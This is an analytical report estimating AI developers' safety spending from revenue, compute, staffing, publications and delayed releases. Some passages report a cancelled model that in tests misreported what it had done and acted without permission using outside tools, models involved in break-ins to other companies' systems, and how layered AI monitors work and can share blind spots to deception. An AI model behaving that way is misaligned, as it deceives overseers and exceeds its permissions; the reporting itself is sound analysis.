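In the table, disclosed figures come from a company's own statements or filings, reported figures come from journalists and analysts, and estimated figures are calculated from the other two. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it is much higher than the past year's actual revenue when a company is growing fast.

| Developer and year | Revenue | Valuation | Operating costs |
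|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | $2 billion annualised at year-end (reported) | $29 billion (reported) | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion (reported) | $157 billion (disclosed) | $12.5 billion (estimated) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion (reported) | $500 billion (reported) | $34 billion (reported) |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $22 billion in nine months (estimated) | $1.25 trillion (reported) | $12.7 billion in the first quarter (estimated) |
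| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.1 billion annualised at year-end (disclosed) | $4.1 billion (reported) | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion (estimated) | $18 billion (reported) | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion (disclosed) | $183 billion (disclosed) | More than $12.6 billion (estimated) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $16.3 billion in six months (disclosed) | $965 billion (disclosed) | $17 billion in six months (estimated) |
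| Google DeepMind, all years | Unknown | None of its own | Unknown |

The valuations for 2023 to 2025 come from funding announcements and press reports of the time.

OpenAI is a private company, so most of its figures come from journalists. The Statesman's *Explained* puts its annualised revenue at roughly $2 billion at the end of 2023 and $25 billion in February 2026. By the end of November 2026 it was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

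OpenAI's actual revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. These figures imply revenue of about $22 billion for the first nine months. In *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, Deutscher (2026) wrote in November that the company's valuation had reportedly reached $1.25 trillion, up from the $852 billion Parameter gives for March.

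OpenAI's operating loss grew from $8.78 billion in 2024 to $20.92 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI’s Fast-Growing Revenues Outpaced by Massive Scale of Losses*. Adding revenue to these losses gives operating costs of about $12.5 billion in 2024 and $34 billion in 2025.

Anthropic's recent figures are firmer, because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), based on an earlier draft, reports 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, 12 times the previous year's. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the 2025 operating loss at more than $8 billion.

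Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.2 billion a year earlier, while its operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion to $693 million. The company also recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, so the operating loss is a better guide to what Anthropic spent. A funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In November it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when its shares began trading, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

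Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, which doesn't publish separate accounts for it. Alphabet's revenue grew from $307 billion in 2023 to just over $400 billion in 2025, but most of that comes from advertising and has little to do with what DeepMind earns or spends. DeepMind's computing power is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts it at the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI is similarly hard to assess because it is now part of SpaceX.

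### What the money buys

Developers spend most of their money on computing power, so a safety budget that counted only salaries would leave out much of the spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has broken down the costs of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two are Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Share of total costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
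|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing power for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column relies on a press report of the company's projections from December 2025. The later filing implies total costs of more than $12.6 billion, so Epoch's total is too low and its percentages may also be inaccurate.

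The table has no separate category for safety. Safety researchers' pay is included in staff costs, and the chips they use are included in research computing, so a company could double or halve its safety work without changing any number in the table.

OpenAI's accounts divide spending by purpose, so elasticities can be calculated for some parts of its budget. Between 2024 and 2025, its revenue grew about 3.5-fold. Research and development grew from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, an elasticity of about 0.7. The cost of serving customers grew from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, as TechSpot reports, an elasticity of about 0.8. Sales and marketing grew from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion, an elasticity of about 1.3. Of these three categories, only sales and marketing took up a rising share of revenue. Safety spending is included in these totals, mostly under research, and could have grown faster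 or slower than they did.

### A week of safety computing at Anthropic

Anthropic has come closest to disclosing a safety budget. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published on 17 September 2026, proposes that developers report how much AI research their AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic included its own figures. Safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems did themselves used about 12%.

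*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If about 60% of that went to research and development, as in Epoch's breakdown for 2025, and the 6% from the July week was typical, safety computing cost about $360 million in the quarter, or $1.4 billion a year. If research and development received only 40%, because spending on serving customers had grown faster, the figure would be about $1 billion a year.

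Safety would then get 2.4% to 3.6% of all Anthropic's computing power, below the constant 5% that Gan assumed in his race model. The 6% is less than a fifth of the one-third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for. But their proposal covered money as well as chips, and safety research may rely more on people and less on computing power than training a new model does.

The 6% figure covers a single week, so it shows no trend, and one large training run could push it up or down. It also depends on which projects Anthropic counts as safety. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could be counted either way. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so they can check such measurements, which would make later figures more useful.

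Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together. Some proposals would require such a shift. Gan cites one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would set a minimum share of computing power for safety research whose results developers share openly.

### Surveys and stock-market filings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks developers about their safety practices and grades them twice a year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. None of the index's 37 indicators measures the size of a safety budget. The closest are the quality of a company's technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

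The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety and Google DeepMind a D. A company could spend heavily on safety and still get a low grade if the panel considered its research ineffective. Some reviewers objected, for instance, that work on detecting dangerous behaviour does not prevent it.

Stock-market filings are another possible source, because companies must describe their costs and risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This duty allows them to spend more on safety than would maximise profit, but it doesn't specify an amount.

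In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing closely, and a safety budget is not among his ten main findings. He argues that Anthropic tries to sound like a normal company by playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a filing written to attract investors may understate a developer's caution, while a report written for people worried about AI may overstate it.

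Some machine-compiled wikis list a safety percentage for every major developer, but they give no basis for the numbers.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety spending. On 5 July 2023 it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to a new "superalignment" team. The team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

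In OpenAI's promise, "secured" could mean chips the company was already using or chips it had contracted to use later. OpenAI also didn't say how quickly the team would get them. It might have meant a fifth of the 2023 total in each of the four years, or a fifth spread over all four, which is 5% a year.

On either reading, the team seems to have received much less than it expected. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts come from people who had left or wouldn't give their names, but they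 agree with each other, and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict them.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have covered a shrinking share of the company's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that computing power from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres. The table uses the stock at the end of 2023 as the amount "secured to date" and is based on the most generous reading of the promise, in which the team keeps a fifth of that stock throughout.

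| End of year | OpenAI's computing power, in H100 chips | 20% of the 2023 stock, as a share of the total | Chips needed for 20% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 5% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1.2% | 340,000 |

Promising safety a share of the chips a company already has is very different from promising it the same share as the company's supply grows. To keep safety's share at a fifth, OpenAI would have had to assign it 17 times as many chips at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023.

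In the summer of 2024, after US senators had asked about OpenAI's safety pledge, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before, but the original pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 and was for research on superintelligent AI. Altman's version is much larger because it applies to current computing power, and it would grow as that power did. It is also easier to meet because any safety work qualifies. A company could count filters that stop a chatbot from giving out dangerous information, or tests it would have run anyway.

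To meet Altman's version, OpenAI would have to spend billions of dollars a year. Epoch cites press reports that the company spent $16 billion on computing power in 2025, a fifth of which is $3.2 billion, or about 24% of its revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that its computing budget for 2026 was $50 billion, a fifth of which is $10 billion. No published accounts show whether the company has spent close to these amounts on safety.

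### Monitoring AI systems at work

In August 2026, OpenAI said that real-time monitoring, which it had begun to require for its most capable models, added about 20% in computing power (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI also paused some of its training.

The 20% is a share of only part of OpenAI's computing power. According to Zhao's *“AI安全”的市场意义* (roughly, "What AI safety means for markets"), the requirement covers three kinds of work on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol: answering customers, running tests, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, is exempt.

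Zhao's article summarises an estimate by the bank Barclays of what such monitoring would cost if the whole industry adopted it. By 2027, Barclays expects almost every leading model to be above the threshold and about 85% of developers' computing power to be in the monitored stages. Monitoring would add $44 billion, or 18%, to a bill of $246 billion, and would make up about 15% of the new total. If the same proportions held for OpenAI and its $50 billion budget included this cost, monitoring would cost it about $7 billion in a full year.

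That $7 billion would be far more than Anthropic seems to spend on computing power for safety research, and it would sharply raise OpenAI's safety share, whatever that share was before. But it is only a projection, and the rule began in August and didn't cover all of OpenAI's models. Barclays also applied the 20% to all the computing power used in reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's figure is a share of the computing power models use to produce answers, so the true cost may be lower.

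Monitoring doesn't have the economies of scale that safety research has, because a developer has to monitor each new conversation. The safety share therefore jumps when monitoring starts and then stays about level. The elasticity would be well above 1 over a period that includes the jump and about 1 afterwards.

Wealth doesn't seem to have caused the jump. Zhao links the new rules to a cluster of accidents between July and September 2026, when OpenAI's models were involved in ten safety incidents, including break-ins to other companies' systems. This fits the growth models' result that greater danger raises the best level of safety spending. Wealth may have made the new rules easier to afford. Barclays notes that some developers keep more than 80% of their revenue from running models after paying for the computing power.

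### Grants to outside researchers

Grants are easier to see than internal budgets because developers announce them, but they are very small relative to the companies' revenues. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million. In December 2023, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered another $10 million for research on controlling superhuman AI. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, through which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds independent research.

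The $10 million programme was about 0.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time, although Schmidt paid part of it. The 2026 grant was about 0.03% of annualised revenue. Judging by these two grants alone, OpenAI's giving fell in dollars and as a share of revenue. But companies make grants irregularly, and two are too few to show a trend.

A developer's safety spending includes money it gives to safety work from its own accounts. In a joint fund, only the developer's own contribution counts, and the companies behind the AI Safety Fund didn't publish their individual contributions.

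The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, is harder to assess. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of its shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It didn't specify how it would divide the money between the two causes or when it would spend it. The money comes from the foundation's shares, not OpenAI's revenue, so it doesn't belong in the company's operating costs. But a higher valuation can directly increase safety spending, because the foundation can give away more when its shares are worth more. If half of the $25 billion went to AI resilience over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, more than 160 times the 2026 grant.

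Anthropic's accounts include charitable gifts of a different kind. Nolan reports that the company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, or a profit of $1.6 billion if staff pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions are left out. Those two items therefore came to about $2.3 billion, most of which could be pay. The contributions are a company expense, but they needn't go to safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has written that he and his co-founders will give away 80% of their wealth. Those gifts would be personal spending, and they would fit the idea that founders value safety more as they grow richer only if a good part of the money went to safety.

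### How fast would safety spending have had to grow?

The table's last column shows how much safety spending would have had to grow to remain a constant share of several measures of a company's size.

| Developer and measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | $2 billion (end of 2023) | $50 billion (November 2026) | 25 times |
| OpenAI, valuation | $29 billion (2023) | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | 43 times |
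| OpenAI, operating costs | $12.5 billion (2024) | $34 billion (2025) | 2.7 times |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue | $0.1 billion (end of 2023) | $47 billion (May 2026) | 470 times |
| Anthropic, valuation | $4.1 billion (2023) | $965 billion (May 2026) | 235 times |
| Anthropic, operating costs | $3.3 billion (first half of 2025) | $17 billion (first half of 2026) | 5 times |
| Anthropic, computing costs | $0.43 billion (2023) | $40 billion a year (third quarter of 2026) | 92 times |

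The $47 billion is Anthropic's own figure, which the investment site Allmind quotes in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

The 6% figure allows a rough test for Anthropic. If its safety computing now costs $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year and has kept pace with revenue by growing 470-fold, it cost only $2 million to $3 million in 2023. That would have been less than 1% of the company's computing bill that year, which is hard to believe of a company founded by people concerned about safety. Its safety computing has therefore almost certainly fallen as a share of revenue.

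The fall says little about Anthropic's priorities, because in 2023 the company was still mainly a research laboratory with almost nothing to sell.

A similar fall can happen within a single year. Suppose Anthropic always gave safety 6% of its research computing. By Epoch's figures, that would have been about $250 million in 2025, or 5% of revenue. Epoch also cites reports that Anthropic spent about $3 billion on computing power in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. If research still received 60% of the total, safety's 6% would have come to about $320 million in those six months, or 2% of revenue, even though safety's share of research computing had not changed.

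Safety work took 2.4% to 3.6% of Anthropic's computing power in July 2026, on the assumptions above. Nobody has published the 2023 share, so it could have risen or fallen since then. If it was 10% in 2023, or about $43 million, the share has fallen by roughly two-thirds or more, even though spending on it has grown at least 23-fold, to $1 billion or more. If it was 2%, the share has risen. Spending in dollars has almost certainly grown, because $1 billion is more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing power in 2023.

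A shortage of cash no longer explains a low share of spending on safety at Anthropic. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half of 2026, and it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. But it has also promised to spend $637 billion on computing power over the coming years, nearly five times what it holds. If a lack of cash held safety spending back, safety's share should now rise, unless the computing payments use up the money first.

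The same calculation can't be made for OpenAI because there is no figure to base it on. If the company kept to Altman's 20%, safety's share of revenue would have risen slightly, from about 24% in 2025 to about 29% in 2026, because OpenAI's spending on computing power tripled while revenue grew somewhat less. If the safety budget stayed at a fifth of the 2023 computing stock, its share of revenue would have fallen sharply. Everything OpenAI has published is consistent with either possibility.

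In the earlier example, a $1 billion project to reduce the risk of extinction would pay for itself if the company funding it were worth $1 trillion. OpenAI's valuation has now passed that level. In 2023, when OpenAI was worth $29 billion, it would have lost most of the $1 billion by funding the project. Whether it would fund such a project now depends on how its leaders judge the risk as well as on its wealth.

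## What do staffing, publications and delayed releases show?

Outsiders who can't see a developer's safety budget can still count its safety staff, sort its published research by topic and look for products it held back. These measures give mixed evidence on whether safety is getting a growing share of the effort. The share of published research that concerns safety has risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. Staff counts from different years cover different kinds of work. Developers delayed or restricted several products in 2026, but accidents and government pressure explain those decisions at least as well as growing wealth.

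### Safety staff

Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and DeepMind together.

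Earlier counts cover different groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI, and that departures had cut the number to about 16. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the number of technical safety researchers worldwide, at both companies and non-profits. It counts people on full-time safety teams, partly from the research each organisation publishes. That method can miss people at large companies, whose teams grow quickly and don't publish everything.

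| Date | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People working on AI alignment worldwide (Hilton) | About 400 |
| Early 2024 | OpenAI staff working on long-term safety (Kokotajlo) | About 30 |
| August 2024 | The same OpenAI group (Kokotajlo) | About 16 |
| 2025 | Technical AI safety researchers worldwide (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | 604 |
| March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four developers (Olson) | About 373 |
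| March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at OpenAI (Olson) | About 200 |

The reported number of safety staff at OpenAI grew more than twelvefold between August 2024 and March 2026, but much of that increase probably comes from a change in who was counted. Kokotajlo counted only people concerned with AI that might escape human control, while a broader count could include people who stop users from misusing ChatGPT or who test it for everyday failures. Mentat points out that Olson's total isn't clearly defined, so even the four companies' numbers may not be comparable.

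The decline Kokotajlo described is better evidence, because he counted the same group twice. OpenAI as a whole was hiring fast at the time, so the group's share of staff must have fallen by more than half. But he had left the company by then, and the count covers only a few months.

OpenAI has also closed several safety teams. It disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, a team that advised on readiness for very powerful AI in October 2024, and a small "mission alignment" team in February 2026. Outsiders can't tell from these closures how much safety work stopped, since OpenAI moved many of the people to other groups. The closures also make the work harder to track, because counts of safety staff may differ on whether to include a researcher who has joined a product team.

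By contrast, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, which works on severe risks from advanced AI, wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. It therefore nearly doubled in about 20 months, while the revenue of DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, rose by only about a quarter between 2022 and 2024. This is the clearest case of safety staff growing faster than revenue at a major developer. However, the team started small, and Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so the comparison is weak evidence of how DeepMind divides its own resources.

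Anthropic's safety staff cannot have grown as fast as its annualised revenue, which rose about 470-fold between the end of 2023 and May 2026. Even if all 170 people left over in Olson's count worked there, Anthropic would have needed to start with less than one safety researcher for their number to grow that much. No company's workforce grows that fast, so it is more useful to compare safety staff with total staff, but nobody has published both figures for Anthropic at two dates.

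Measuring safety staff as a share of total staff is also biased, because the share can fall when a developer hires more people outside research. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, including 500 researchers, of whom 100 work on safety. It then grows to 4,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 work on safety. Safety's share of total staff has halved from 10% to 5%, but its share of research staff is still 20%. OpenAI's spending on sales and marketing grew faster than its research spending in 2025, so a fall in safety's share of its total staff might only reflect a larger sales force.

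Headcounts also leave out the computing power each person uses and the work of engineers who build safeguards as part of another job. They probably understate safety work at companies that spread it across many teams. They overstate the work on existential risk when they include people who mainly make products more reliable.

### Published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) measured the share of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that concerns safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each piece was about safety, AI capabilities or something else. He counted a piece as safety research if its estimated probability of being about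 safety was above one half. He then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share changed over time.

OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell. Finke calls Anthropic's decline "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. He suggests that Anthropic may do as much safety research as before but publish more about its products, such as its programming tool Claude Code.

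The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post could move a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. The model also classified work by title alone, and a title often doesn't show whether a paper on a topic such as making models follow instructions is about safety or about selling a better product. The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap, so any ranking of them would be unreliable.

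The count also missed some of Anthropic's safety research. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out in the comments that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed to add the blog in a later version. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over the years, that shift alone could produce the downward trend.

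DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots. These papers lower the share of its publications that are about safety, but that doesn't mean the company neglects the safety of its most capable models.

A commenter raised a more basic objection, that developers publish safety research much more readily than methods for making their best models more capable, because rivals could copy those methods. Finke replied that he expected successful capability research to be published after about six months, but the commenter said that leading developers rarely share it. If so, safety makes up a much smaller share of developers' research than of their publications.

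For example, a developer might have 30 safety projects and 170 capability projects, so safety is 15% of its research. If it publishes 80% of the safety projects and 10% of the capability projects, outsiders see 24 safety papers and 17 capability papers, and safety appears to be 59% of its research. If the developer then starts publishing 20% of its capability projects, the apparent share drops to 41%, though nobody has changed what they work on.

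Publications are an even weaker guide to spending. A short post counts as one piece, and so does a year-long project that uses hundreds of chips. Finke considers this the biggest fault in his analysis. He suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help account for staff time but not computing power. Monitoring AI systems at work, which may now be OpenAI's largest safety cost, might produce only a few papers a year.

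### What the Safety Index says about resources

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index mostly grades conduct, and a company can improve some of its grades for very little money, for example by publishing a whistleblowing policy or the standing instructions it gives a chatbot. The institute's survey asks companies about their safety teams, but the index doesn't use the answers to compare team sizes.

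The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and recommended that it build a substantial one. xAI did not answer the survey, so the institute could have missed a team, but Olson's count of two or three people supports its finding. xAI's record is strong evidence that a founder's wealth is not enough to produce a large safety team.

Meta is another awkward case because it is far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI, with large profits from advertising, yet the panel gave it an F for existential safety. But the grade measures conduct rather than spending, and Meta's models were less capable than the leading ones, which might justify less caution.

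The grades have not risen with the companies' valuations either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, both companies' valuations rose considerably, while Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. But the index added two indicators in that time, so a small change in grade means little.

### Should a company count the products it holds back?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the safety share includes consumption that people forgo because of bans and delays. The closest equivalent for a company is income it could have earned but gave up for safety. Leaving this out would make a developer that cancels a dangerous product look no more careful than one that releases it. The income should count if the company would have released the product had it not been for the danger.

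The best-known example is from OpenAI, which in September 2026 cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. In tests, the model was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

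How much OpenAI sacrificed by cancelling the release is debatable. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. Customers also dislike software that misreports its own work, so OpenAI might have acted to protect its sales. But the same faults would be dangerous in a more capable system, and work to correct them could reduce the risk of losing control of one.

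Other developers have also held products back, for various reasons. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google executives told staff in December 2022 that the company was moving cautiously on chatbots because mistakes could damage its reputation. Anthropic later restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

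| Product | What happened | Who decided | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Kept for research | Anthropic | Hardly any commercial business yet |
| Google chatbot, 2022 | Later release | Google | Harm to its reputation |
| Mythos, 2026 | Restricted access | Anthropic | Liability for cyberattacks |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspension | US government | None needed |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Staggered release | US government, by request | Good relations with the government |
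| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Slower release, with businesses first | OpenAI | Shortage of computing power |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancellation | OpenAI | Unreliable product |

Delays that a government imposes count toward society's safety share, because people go without the product whether the government or the company causes the delay. But they don't show that the company was willing to pay for safety. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. OpenAI may have lost income as a result, but the decision reflects the government's caution more than the company's.

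Anthropic gave up income more directly when it refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions and lost a Pentagon contract. This loss is easier to measure than most because the contract had a stated value of up to $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic's objections were about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so only part of the sacrifice, if any, reduced extinction risk.

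### What does a delay cost?

OpenAI slowed its work at several points in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and that it expanded testing and paused some internal work. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that only businesses could use it at first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would otherwise have released the model, so the 27 days between the two announcements do not measure the delay.

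OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release, and says that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It attributes "great cost and delays" to the new security requirements but gives no dollar figure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also says that stricter requirements are slowing releases.

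Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI roughly $1.2 billion in revenue over two months. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, although quarterly revenue had grown by nearly 50% over the summer. The estimate assumes that revenue would have kept growing at that pace, and that the cancellation was the only reason it didn't. OpenAI earned about $8.3 billion in those two months, so on these assumptions it gave up about 13% of what it could have earned.

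The true figure is probably much lower. Revenue might have slowed anyway, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve more customers loses less by delaying a product that would attract them. The $1.2 billion is also revenue, not profit, and OpenAI avoided the cost of running the model for the missing customers.

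Some costs of a delay could be larger than the lost sales. If a pause lets a rival overtake, the company may lose customers for years, and a late training run can delay every model built on it. But chips left idle by one project can often be used elsewhere to serve customers or run safety tests. An estimate should not count those chips both as safety spending and as part of the cost of the delay.

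Commercial motives are hard to rule out. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (roughly, "Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI pauses frontier training for two weeks"), notes that the August pause came as investors were complaining about slow growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen by 18% from the first quarter to the second, far less than Anthropic's. Liu reports online speculation that developers might start to blame safety for disappointing training runs, and outsiders would struggle to tell such excuses from real safety concerns. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the hacking incident in July gave it a good reason to stop.

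Some decisions have openly mixed motives. OpenAI shelved a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT in March 2026, saying it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people, but Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) also describes the project as another abandoned "side quest". Counting all the lost income as safety spending would exaggerate the company's caution. Looking only at announced delays can also understate it, since outsiders never hear about most of the products a company decides not to develop.

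### Do the measures agree?

The measures conflict, even for the same company. At OpenAI, the share of publications on safety rose between 2016 and 2025, but the number of people working on long-term safety fell by almost half in 2024. At Anthropic, the share of publications on safety fell, but the company held back Mythos and turned down military work. At DeepMind, the safety team and the share of publications on safety both grew, though the data on staffing and publications overlap for less than two years.

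The recent delays are the best evidence that developers will give up something for safety, but they are poor evidence that wealth is the reason. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, when it had almost no revenue. Google was already one of the richest companies in the world when it held back its chatbot, and it released one within months of ChatGPT's success, when its wealth had barely changed but it had a new competitor.

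Developers have also become less willing to promise a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, in some cases because competitors might not stop. OpenAI paused some of its training two months after the institute finished collecting evidence, so a weaker promise doesn't always mean less caution. But the company has since said that the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and it now wants rules that would bind its rivals too. This fits Gan's model of a race between developers.

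### When AI does the safety research

AI systems now do some of the safety work, which makes staff numbers and spending harder to interpret. OpenAI's monitoring begins with small detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. People step in only when the system raises an urgent alert. This takes a lot of computing power but few additional staff, so a headcount would miss most of the increase in safety work. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon.

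Spending can also fall while the amount of safety work rises. Suppose a human expert charges $100 to check one record of an AI system's behaviour, and an AI reviewer does it equally well for $5. If the developer switches to the AI reviewer and checks ten times as many records, its spending falls by half.

More checks don't necessarily add safety, because an AI reviewer may share the weaknesses of the model it checks, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. Ten reviews that all miss the same kind of deception give little more protection than one. The layered growth model assumes independent safeguards, and AI systems that check each other are unlikely to be independent.

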